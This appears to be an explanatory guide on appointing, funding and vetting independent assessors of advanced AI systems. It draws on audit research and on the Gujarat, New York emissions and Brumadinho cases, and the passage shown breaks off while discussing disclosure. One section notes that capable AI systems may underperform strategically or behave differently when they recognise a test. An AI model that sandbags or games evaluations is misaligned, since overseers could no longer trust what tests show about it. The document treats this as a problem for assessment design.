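# How to choose and judge third-party assessors of advanced AI systems

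## What third-party assessment of an AI system is and how it can fail

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system or its developer by a person or organization separate from both the developer and its customers. Some assessors test whether a system has dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others look for misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developer or users did not intend, or check whether the developer keeps its published safety commitments. The assessor then reports a conclusion to outsiders who lack the access or training to reach one themselves.

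Finance has used outside auditors since the nineteenth century, but in AI the practice is new and has been mostly voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers choose whether to take part and usually settle the terms in confidential contracts. That is changing. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). State legislatures, including Illinois's, have also begun to create a legal basis for such audits. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition welcomes this in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

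### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product, as when an AI company's safety team tests a new model before release. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, like a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

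Under the ISO/IEC definition, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, says AI developers may use outsiders to confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods of their own, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A biologist who writes test questions to the developer's specifications and hands the results to the developer's team belongs in the last group and arguably counts as a first party. When a company's safety report mentions "external experts", it is worth finding out who chose the methods and who controlled the wording of the conclusion.

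Government bodies are harder to classify. ISO/IEC counts regulators that enforce product law as second parties, since they represent users. A government institute that neither regulates nor buys the model it tests fits the third-party definition, but less clearly if the same government plans to use the model.

The vocabulary also separates independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor that shares no owners or directors with an AI company is formally independent of it, but its impartiality is in doubt if it could lose its largest contract by reporting bad news.

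### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, biologists might ask a model questions about laboratory protocols to learn whether it could help a novice past a difficult step in making a weapon. The result is a measurement, and it does not settle whether the developer should release the model. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, similarly explains that testing can support a formal statement that a product meets its requirements, but does not include that statement.

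In an audit, an assessor checks claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence, and signs a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first AI audits, but place it at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for grading confidence. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. The review covered the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards.

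Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. For example, an AI company can obtain an ISO 27001 certificate for how it manages information security. The certificate gives customers some evidence of how the company protects its data, but not of whether its model would help someone write malicious code. Certificates also need repeated checks to stay valid, which ISO/IEC calls "surveillance". AI developers change their systems often enough that an assessor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

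In accreditation, an authority attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. An accreditation covers only the activities it names, so one for checking management systems is no evidence that a firm can test for biological weapons risk. The chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, argues about the standing of AI auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), but the firm has an interest in that argument because it sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme, with tiers and specialist endorsements, for audits of the most advanced developers' overall safety in January 2026.

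### Who assesses advanced AI in late 2026

Non-profit evaluators did much of the early work, and they tend to specialise. Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI systems, SecureBio on biological risk, and Transluce on methods that use a model's internal workings. The independence of non-profit evaluators has become a political question. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk.

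Specialist firms include Irregular, which evaluates AI models, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which try to break through models' safeguards. Schellman comes from conventional security assessment. Government institutes differ widely in size. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has a yearly budget of £66 million and a technical staff of more than 100, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Accounting firms, which have long experience of audit procedure, have also entered the field. EY, which sells assurance, promotes independent assurance of AI in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026).

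Qualified assessors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that specialised assessment bodies employed only a few hundred people full-time on the most advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum likewise found few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments.

No kind of assessor is best on every count. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including aircraft certification and the audit of company accounts. In their scheme, public bodies are highly independent but cannot add staff quickly. Auditors chosen by the company they examine have more flexible resources, but tend to be lenient in the hope of repeat work. These are idealised types from the auditing literature, and the study did not measure which regimes catch more faults. It does suggest that anyone appointing an assessor should ask separately about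 independence, resources, competence and access.

### The chance that an assessment leads to action

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is one of the two most cited definitions in research on financial auditing. *Measuring audit quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, also discusses a later definition by DeFond and Zhang, under which a better audit gives greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. DeAngelo's definition is more useful for choosing an assessor because it separates finding a fault from disclosing it, and a failure to find faults needs a different remedy from a failure to disclose them.

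*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes the full wording, which refers to the probability as the market assesses it. Quality in this sense is an estimate by people who cannot watch the audit. Their estimate can be badly wrong, particularly in AI, where the contract and much of the method stay private.

For AI safety a third factor is needed, because a reported danger does no less harm if nobody responds. The chance that an assessment leads to action on a serious problem, where one exists, is then:

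P(detect) × P(report, given detection) × P(action, given a report)

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, illustrates all three factors. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, which left the regulator less able to find faults. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were meant to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. When technical experts did speak up, managers often overruled them to protect the timetable, and a two-factor measure would have counted those cases as successes.

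Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor detects 60% of serious problems and reports half of those, and someone acts on 80% of the reports. Then 24% of serious problems are acted on (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24), and about three in four go without a remedy.

| Invented case | Detection | Reporting | Action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Better expertise | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
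| Better independence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a team that reports half of what it finds cannot get above 0.5, however good its tests become. Raising the smallest factor also increases the product most. From the starting position, a rise of 0.1 in reporting adds 0.048 to the product, compared with 0.040 for detection and 0.030 for action.

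The first two factors also determine how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Simunic and Stein describe readers of accounts as revising their prior estimate of the chance of a serious error according to the auditor's credibility. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of a serious problem at 20% before the assessment, and that the assessor never raises a false alarm. With detection at 0.6 and reporting at 0.5, the assessor fails to report 70% of serious problems. The chance of a problem after a clean report is then (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%, only slightly lower than before. With both factors at 0.9, the chance would fall to about 4.5%.

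### Four failures and the factors they lower

Assessors with little expertise are less likely to detect problems. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, hacking contests that developers use to measure a model's skill at cyberattack. These may measure puzzle-solving rather than the ability to carry out real attacks, and an assessor who has never worked in computer security is unlikely to notice. Assessors are also less likely to detect problems when they are short of time. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing power and staff.

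Checklist testing also makes even a capable assessor less likely to detect problems. It means confirming that listed items or documents exist without checking whether the risk is under control. Carnahan and Phelps describe a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass every item and still be dangerous. The AI equivalent would be confirming that a company has a written policy on cyberattack misuse without trying to get past its safeguards. US audit inspectors have repeatedly criticised box-checking in financial audits.

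Fee dependence, an assessor's reliance on income from the company it assesses, mainly affects reporting. In a companion paper of 1981, which Simunic and Stein summarise, DeAngelo explained how the pressure arises. An auditor bids below cost to win a client, expecting to recover the loss in later years, when familiarity makes the work cheaper. The client can then pressure the auditor by threatening to switch to another firm, which would take away those later profits. But an auditor caught yielding to one client may lose the others, so a large firm with many clients has more to lose by cheating. DeAngelo's explanation of the pressure depends on a significant learning curve in auditing, and Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown one.

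The counterweight is probably weaker in AI, where there are few leading developers and a specialist assessor may depend heavily on one or two of them. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem, because an evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's cooperation to get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on assessors to avoid or soften unwelcome findings.

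Capture occurs when an assessor or regulator drifts towards serving those it is meant to check. It can happen without payment, through long deference to the company's engineers and schedule, as the aviation regulator's relations with Boeing suggest. Like fee dependence, capture makes an assessor less likely to report what it finds, but both can also weaken the search. An assessor reluctant to deliver bad news has reason to accept a narrow scope or to leave an odd result unexamined. If reporting in the invented example fell to 0.3 and detection to 0.4, the product would drop from 0.24 to just under 0.10. Expertise and independence are therefore less separable in practice than the formula suggests, because an expert team under pressure may never use the skills it was chosen for.

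### Two limits of the comparison with finance

DeAngelo could speak of a "breach" because accounting has established rules, but AI has no settled criteria of that kind. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and that the threshold for passing is often unstated. Two competent assessors can therefore test the same model and disagree without either having made a mistake. A detection rate has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the assessor should detect, so the criteria need to be written down before work starts. They will also need revision as AI changes. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in 2026 that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

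The other difference is that an AI system may behave differently when tested. A company's managers may falsify a ledger, but the ledger does not react to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect systems to become more likely to perform poorly for strategic reasons as they grow more capable. A low score on a test of dangerous capability could then mean either that the system lacks the ability or that it did not display it. If the system can tell a test from ordinary use, repeating the test would not show which is true, and the assessor would need other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of its behaviour in real use.

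## Deciding who appoints and pays the assessor

The pressure on an assessor that depends on fees varies with who pays it and who can choose and replace it. A developer can both choose and pay the assessor, or it can pay while another body chooses. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers both fund AI assessment now. Under the plan the White House announced in December 2026, developers will hire their own auditors, as companies do in most other industries. The best evidence that a different arrangement changes what auditors report comes from factories in western India.

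### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

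*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

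The researchers worked with the regulator in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly divided a provisional list of 633 plants and then removed those that turned out to be exempt from the audit rule. That left 473 plants, with 233 under a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010 and 240 under the old one. The reformed scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
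- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest margin.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

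Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the backcheck teams to a sample of plants under the old scheme. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates in chimney gases, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backcheck teams found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

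The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old scheme, the backchecks found about 44% of readings over the limit, so auditors were passing roughly two-thirds of violations. Under the reformed scheme, they passed about one in seven. These are net figures, since auditors can also report a compliant reading as a violation. In DeAngelo's terms, the probability that an auditor would both find and report a breach rose from about a third to well over four-fifths. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the reformed scheme still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

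Nine audit firms worked under both schemes at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed scheme than at a plant in the other. Attracting more honest auditors therefore cannot fully explain the reforms' success. An assessor's good record under one set of terms may be a poor guide to its conduct under another.

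Plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old scheme. A few very dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of this difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported their pollution truthfully. The regulator issued closure notices or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

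### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and say they cannot separate the effects of its parts. The experiment therefore does not show that central payment alone would make auditors honest, and their reasoning suggests it would not. An unmonitored auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings, and if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

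Some weaker evidence exists on individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at a plant under the old scheme also reported more accurately at plants under that scheme. But the researchers did not randomise either of these, and other changes at the same time could have contributed.

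The whole package would be hard to copy in AI. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later and treat its reading as the truth. But two teams testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks may get different results because one was better at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A bonus for matching the second team could then reward conformity or punish the assessor that found more. Repeating a sample of tests is still worthwhile, as long as someone investigates disagreements before deciding who was wrong.

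Duflo and colleagues also measured effects over only two years, and they warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Fixed prices and free choice in New York

Vehicle emissions tests in New York State show more clearly what happens when the customer chooses the tester. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot undercut one another. But they earn far more from later repairs than from the tests, so they want drivers to come back.

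Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in a station's pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise means that with one more competitor nearby, a station passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

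Higher pass rates could have causes other than cheating, and the researchers could not watch the tests, so they looked for cases where the pattern should disappear if the fear of losing customers caused it. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The overall rise in pass rates was almost entirely in cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the rules make it easier for a mechanic to get a faulty car through by clearing its stored fault codes. New stations, which most needed customers, responded at least three times as strongly to competition as established ones. The study is observational, but a rival explanation, such as better-kept cars in busy areas, would have to account for all these patterns.

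So a fixed fee does not protect a test if the customer can switch to another tester. Leniency also appeared where testers had the most discretion, and AI assessors have wide discretion. They decide how many days to spend on elicitation, which tools to give the model, and whether to investigate an odd result further. An assessor could make a half-hearted attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities and then truthfully report that it found none.

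### A refused certificate at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed above the Brazilian town of Brumadinho. BTW Media reports that 270 people died. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD had declared it stable four months earlier.

Another firm, Tractebel, had apparently refused to certify the dam. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reported in March 2019 on a filing by Brazilian prosecutors. According to the filing, Vale then told Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, that it would no longer carry out the regular inspections. Vale cited differences over the criteria for judging safety. The prosecutors relied on unnamed witnesses. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* gives a fuller sequence, also from the Brazilian authorities. TÜV SÜD signed a detailed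 audit of the dam in June 2018, Vale engaged Tractebel for the September certificate, and Vale rehired TÜV SÜD after Tractebel refused. On this account, Vale could return to a firm that had already approved the dam rather than search for a compliant one.

Prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD falsely certified the Brumadinho dam to avoid losing Vale as a client, but both companies deny having known that it was unsafe, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*. TÜV SÜD says in a statement that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. A parallel investigation in Germany is examining allegations that inspectors found the dam less stable than required and adopted faulty new calculations instead of refusing to sign, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal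 investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. In May 2026 the Munich prosecutor expected to finish investigating by early 2027.

The motive for the second signature therefore remains an allegation, and the order of events rests largely on the prosecutors' account. One disaster also cannot show how common such replacements are. But if the account is right, it illustrates a danger that the emissions study could only infer from averages. A client that may replace its assessor needs to find only one firm willing to sign, and readers of the certificate cannot tell how many others refused.

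### The case for letting the developer choose and pay

Defenders of the usual arrangement first point to reputation, which DeAngelo expected to restrain large auditors. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in concentrated markets, and in a separate paper they found some evidence that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more. The argument is worth considering for AI assessment because that market is concentrated, with only a handful of specialist bodies.

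Reputation was a poor safeguard in the cases above. New York's drivers favored lenient garages, so a reputation for strictness would have lost a garage customers. TÜV SÜD was an established international firm with a name to protect, but it withdrew from dam safety assessments only after the dam had failed, as Mining Weekly's *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster* (2019) reported. Reputation restrains an assessor only if outsiders can discover that it was wrong. A dam collapse is obvious, but nobody may ever trace a cyberattack back to a model, let alone to a weak test of that model under a confidential contract. Duflo and colleagues add that, judging by recent American experience, even very concentrated audit markets have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

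Speed is a better argument for letting developers appoint their own assessors. A developer that plans to release a model next month can sign a contract this week, whereas Stein and colleagues describe the tendering behind publicly appointed auditors as inflexible. Assigning an assessor after the release is of little use. Assigning one well before any particular model needs testing would avoid this problem. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and an AI assessor has just as much to learn about a developer's tools and training methods.

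The strongest argument for letting developers choose their assessors is access. A developer will show more to people it trusts, and an unwelcome assessor may get slow replies and a restricted version of the model. Assigned auditors in Gujarat did get access, however. About 70% of the plants in the reformed scheme submitted an audit each year, against 74% and then 64% of the others, and neither difference was statistically significant. Those plants were legally required to submit an audit and could be closed if they didn't. Where an AI developer has no such duty, the worry about access is well founded. A body that assigns assessors without securing their right of entry may get less information than the developer would have given to a firm it chose.

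### Who could still press the assessor

Changing the source of the money moves the pressure and may reduce it, but every arrangement leaves someone with influence over the assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who could still press it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | The developer | The developer, through the next contract and access to the next model |
| Developers pay into a pool that assigns | The pool's managers | Large contributors, if they can leave the pool or sit on its board |
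| Regulator's levy | The regulator | Politicians who control the regulator, and developers who lobby them |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer, if it fears losing the developer's premium |
| Philanthropy pays | Usually the assessor itself, with the developer's consent | Donors, and the developer through access |
| Government tests the model | The government | Ministers who want to promote the industry or use the model, and the developer where access is voluntary |

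A pool comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. It breaks the link between a favourable report and the next fee, but only if contributors cannot leave when they dislike the result. There are so few developers that losing one large contributor might force the pool to cut its work, which would give that company much the same power over the pool as a client has over an auditor it can dismiss. Random assignment also needs several competent candidates. For some subjects, such as biological weapons, a pool might have only one or two qualified assessors, and its managers would then have to choose by published criteria.

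A levy prevents companies from withdrawing their funding because the law requires them to pay. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. But a levy would give companies a reason to lobby over its size and use, and legislators who dislike a critical report can cut the assessor's budget.

Insurers are plausible candidates to appoint and pay assessors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues make this argument, and *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how insurers might require audits before covering AI companies or the businesses that rely on them. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to investigate a catastrophe far larger than that limit, or one that the policy excludes. Some insurers have already asked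 governments about excluding AI risks. Competing insurers might also choose undemanding assessors to win a developer's business, much as New York's garages competed for drivers. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, measurable losses than to the severe harms that most concern AI assessors.

An assessor funded by philanthropy doesn't need a fee from the developer, but it still needs the developer's consent. Donors can also influence what the assessor looks for, and having several donors helps reduce that influence. A grant may end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, so the assessor needs reserves or grants that last several years.

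Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and verifying the claims takes a lot of resources. Private assessors under public oversight would handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. In the nine regimes they compared, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain and the industry had few firms. In cybersecurity for nuclear power, for example, public bodies judge the audits themselves. This comparison describes what governments have done and is not evidence that it worked. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing.

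Paying assessors from public funds does not guarantee their independence either, as the US aviation regulator showed when it deferred to Boeing. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or to use their models in defence, has its own reasons to want a favourable result.

Brundage and colleagues reasonably recommend no single payment model, since the evidence on the alternatives is thin. The evidence on who should choose the assessor is stronger. The Gujarat reforms took that choice away from the plants, and in New York inspectors were more lenient where drivers had more options, even though the fee was fixed. A pool or levy that assigns assessors therefore has the best support among the private arrangements, though nobody has tried either on an AI developer.

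### What evaluators accept from developers

The leading evaluators have reached opposite conclusions about fees. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described an earlier, less strict policy that allowed some money from such employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

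METR does accept free access and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models, from the companies it assesses, for its evaluations and its other research and engineering. An evaluator that had built its research around this benefit in kind would find it hard to do without. METR also says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise. One result was a "silent exit option", which seems to have let a company withdraw without publicity. METR thus made a concession to keep developers participating, even though it took no fees.

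Apollo Research generally asks for payment at fair market value. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and better established industries, until other mechanisms become promising. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, which Illinois's new law on AI audits also forbids. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so that a developer cannot reward it outside the contract.

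METR's policy removes the most obvious pressure, but it depends on donors continuing to pay for a service that benefits some of the world's richest companies. Apollo's could grow with demand, though it creates a direct financial tie. The size of that tie is known and a reader can ask for it, while the value of continued access is much harder to disclose.

AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing and plans only pilot audits of its own, takes a position between the two. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor supplies a majority of its funds. Its donors include current, non-executive employees of frontier developers, whose money METR would refuse, and an insurer that specialises in AI. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also offered it free use of their models. An appointing body that asked these three organisations only whether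 they take money from developers would learn too little about their ties. It should ask separately about fees, donations from staff, free computing and access.

### How much of an assessor's income one client may supply

Financial auditing has numerical limits on how much an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's global code, sets a 15% threshold for clients of public interest, such as listed companies. If one of these clients supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must arrange an outside review of its work, and after five years it must normally resign. Britain's Financial Reporting Council is stricter and bars a firm from auditing a listed company whose fees will regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income.

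The prices here are only illustrative because most contracts are confidential. If an assessor has a yearly income of $4 million, a $600,000 audit provides 15% of that income and a $1 million audit provides 25%. The assessor would need a yearly income of more than $6.7 million for the $1 million audit to provide less than 15%, and more than $10 million for it to provide less than 10%.

Few specialists are comfortably above that size. Kahn reported that AVERI set a target of $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026. At AVERI's cost per head, Apollo would need between $7 million and $9 million a year, and a single $1 million audit would supply 11% to 14% of that. The comparison is crude, since a research institute and an evaluator spend differently. But if the cost per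 head is roughly right, $1 million buys only about two person-years of work, so an assessor could not get under the limit by charging less without also reducing the assessment.

The small number of clients matters even more than the assessor's size. If an assessor's only income is equal fees from developers, it needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Five equal clients would each supply 20%, however large the assessor grew. The assessor would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere to get each client below 15%, and more than half to get each below 10%. In practice, clients would not pay equal amounts, so the largest would usually be further over the limit.

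A strict 10% rule would therefore exclude many specialists and favour large accounting and testing firms, for which a $1 million fee is a tiny share of revenue. The gain in independence might not be worth it if the specialists are better at finding dangerous capabilities. A large firm's low percentage can also be misleading, because the partner or team in charge may depend on the client even if the firm does not, and the firm may hope to sell the client consulting as well.

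In AI, the British threshold makes more sense as a trigger for safeguards than as a ban. Above 10%, the assessor could publish the share and have a second assessor review its conclusions. Above 15%, it could continue only for a limited period or if a body other than the developer had assigned it. The calculation should include fees and the market price of any free computing. Under a pool or levy, a developer's share matters less because the developer cannot withhold the money. The assessor should instead report how much it depends on the pool.

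### Terms for the appointment

A regulator or pool that can assign an assessor should do so, and should secure the right of access at the same time. It should also set the fee before work begins, high enough to cover the staff time and computing that the assessment needs. In Gujarat, the going rate for an audit was low enough to suggest that something was wrong. A buyer quoted far less than the work costs should ask which tests the assessor plans to leave out.

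If the developer still chooses the assessor, the contract can reduce the developer's leverage. It can set a term of several years, require full payment if the developer ends the work early, and guarantee access throughout, so that an assessor that reports an unwelcome finding on one model can still examine the next. The developer should also have to tell its board and any regulator about each assessor that declined to sign or that it replaced, and include the assessor's own explanation. If the prosecutors are right about Brumadinho, under a rule like this the authorities would have learned of Tractebel's refusal about four months before the dam collapsed.

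## Checking the assessor for conflicts of interest

A contract can protect an assessor from dismissal, and a pool can pay its fee, but the people who do the work may still own shares in the auditee, have close friends there or want a job there. Before discussing methods or dates, whoever appoints the assessor should ask about five kinds of tie:

1. Equity: shares, options or other stakes in the auditee that the assessor, its staff or their households hold.
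2. Other services: any other business between the assessor and the auditee, or their parent companies, whichever of them pays.
3. Staff: people on the team who used to work for the auditee, or who hope to.
4. Shared funders: donors or investors who support the assessor and also have a stake in the auditee.
5. Goodwill: anything the auditee could withdraw at will, such as early access to models, free computing or office space.

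The list runs roughly from ties that are easy to document and end to ties that nobody can remove entirely.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors are independent in fact if only accuracy affects their conclusions, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted a test of appearance. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

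A declaration of interests may not show whether an assessor is biased. An expert who owns shares in an AI company may still judge its models fairly, and assessors with nothing to declare may share the company's blind spots because they trained with its staff. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) criticize the American accounting profession for responding to its crises mostly with changes to appearance. In the 1980s it set up new committees and intensified peer review, but did not pursue firmer standards or the threat of discipline.

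An appointing body can observe only the appearance of a conflict of interest, so it has to start with that. But a conflict-of-interest rule does little good unless it would change what an assessor notices or reports.

### How honest professionals become biased

DeAngelo's account of auditing, like most economic ones, assumes that an auditor who finds a breach chooses whether to reveal it. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They call the more common process "moral seduction", in which pressures build gradually and slant a professional's conclusions without the professional noticing.

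Professional auditors, much like other people, look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have a stake in and examine contrary evidence more harshly. The form of an audit adds to the problem because auditors review accounts that the client has prepared, and people are more willing to accept a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves.

Small concessions then lead to larger ones. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. When the client goes slightly too far in the second year, objecting would call the earlier decision into question, so the auditor doesn't. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. The same could happen to an AI assessor who accepts a developer's explanation that a badly written test caused a model's deceptive answer. If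 the next model gave a similar answer, explaining it differently would cast doubt on the assessor's first report.

The threat of a lawsuit does little to stop assessors from favoring their clients. Upsetting a client has immediate and certain consequences, while legal trouble is distant and may never come. The threat also doesn't deter assessors who sincerely believe in their own judgement, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

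The four-year story is a hypothesis, not a reconstruction of a real audit, but there is better evidence for its first step. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements shifted along with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

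Some assessors cheat knowingly, as many auditors in Gujarat presumably did, and repeat measurements can catch them. Unintentional bias calls instead for removing the assessor's reason to prefer one answer, or hiding the information that would let that preference affect the assessment.

### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in a 2005 experiment. Advisers who had looked closely at a jar of coins advised people who had seen it only from a distance and had to guess its value. Some advisers earned more when the guessers guessed too high. When the guessers learned of this incentive, those advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener.

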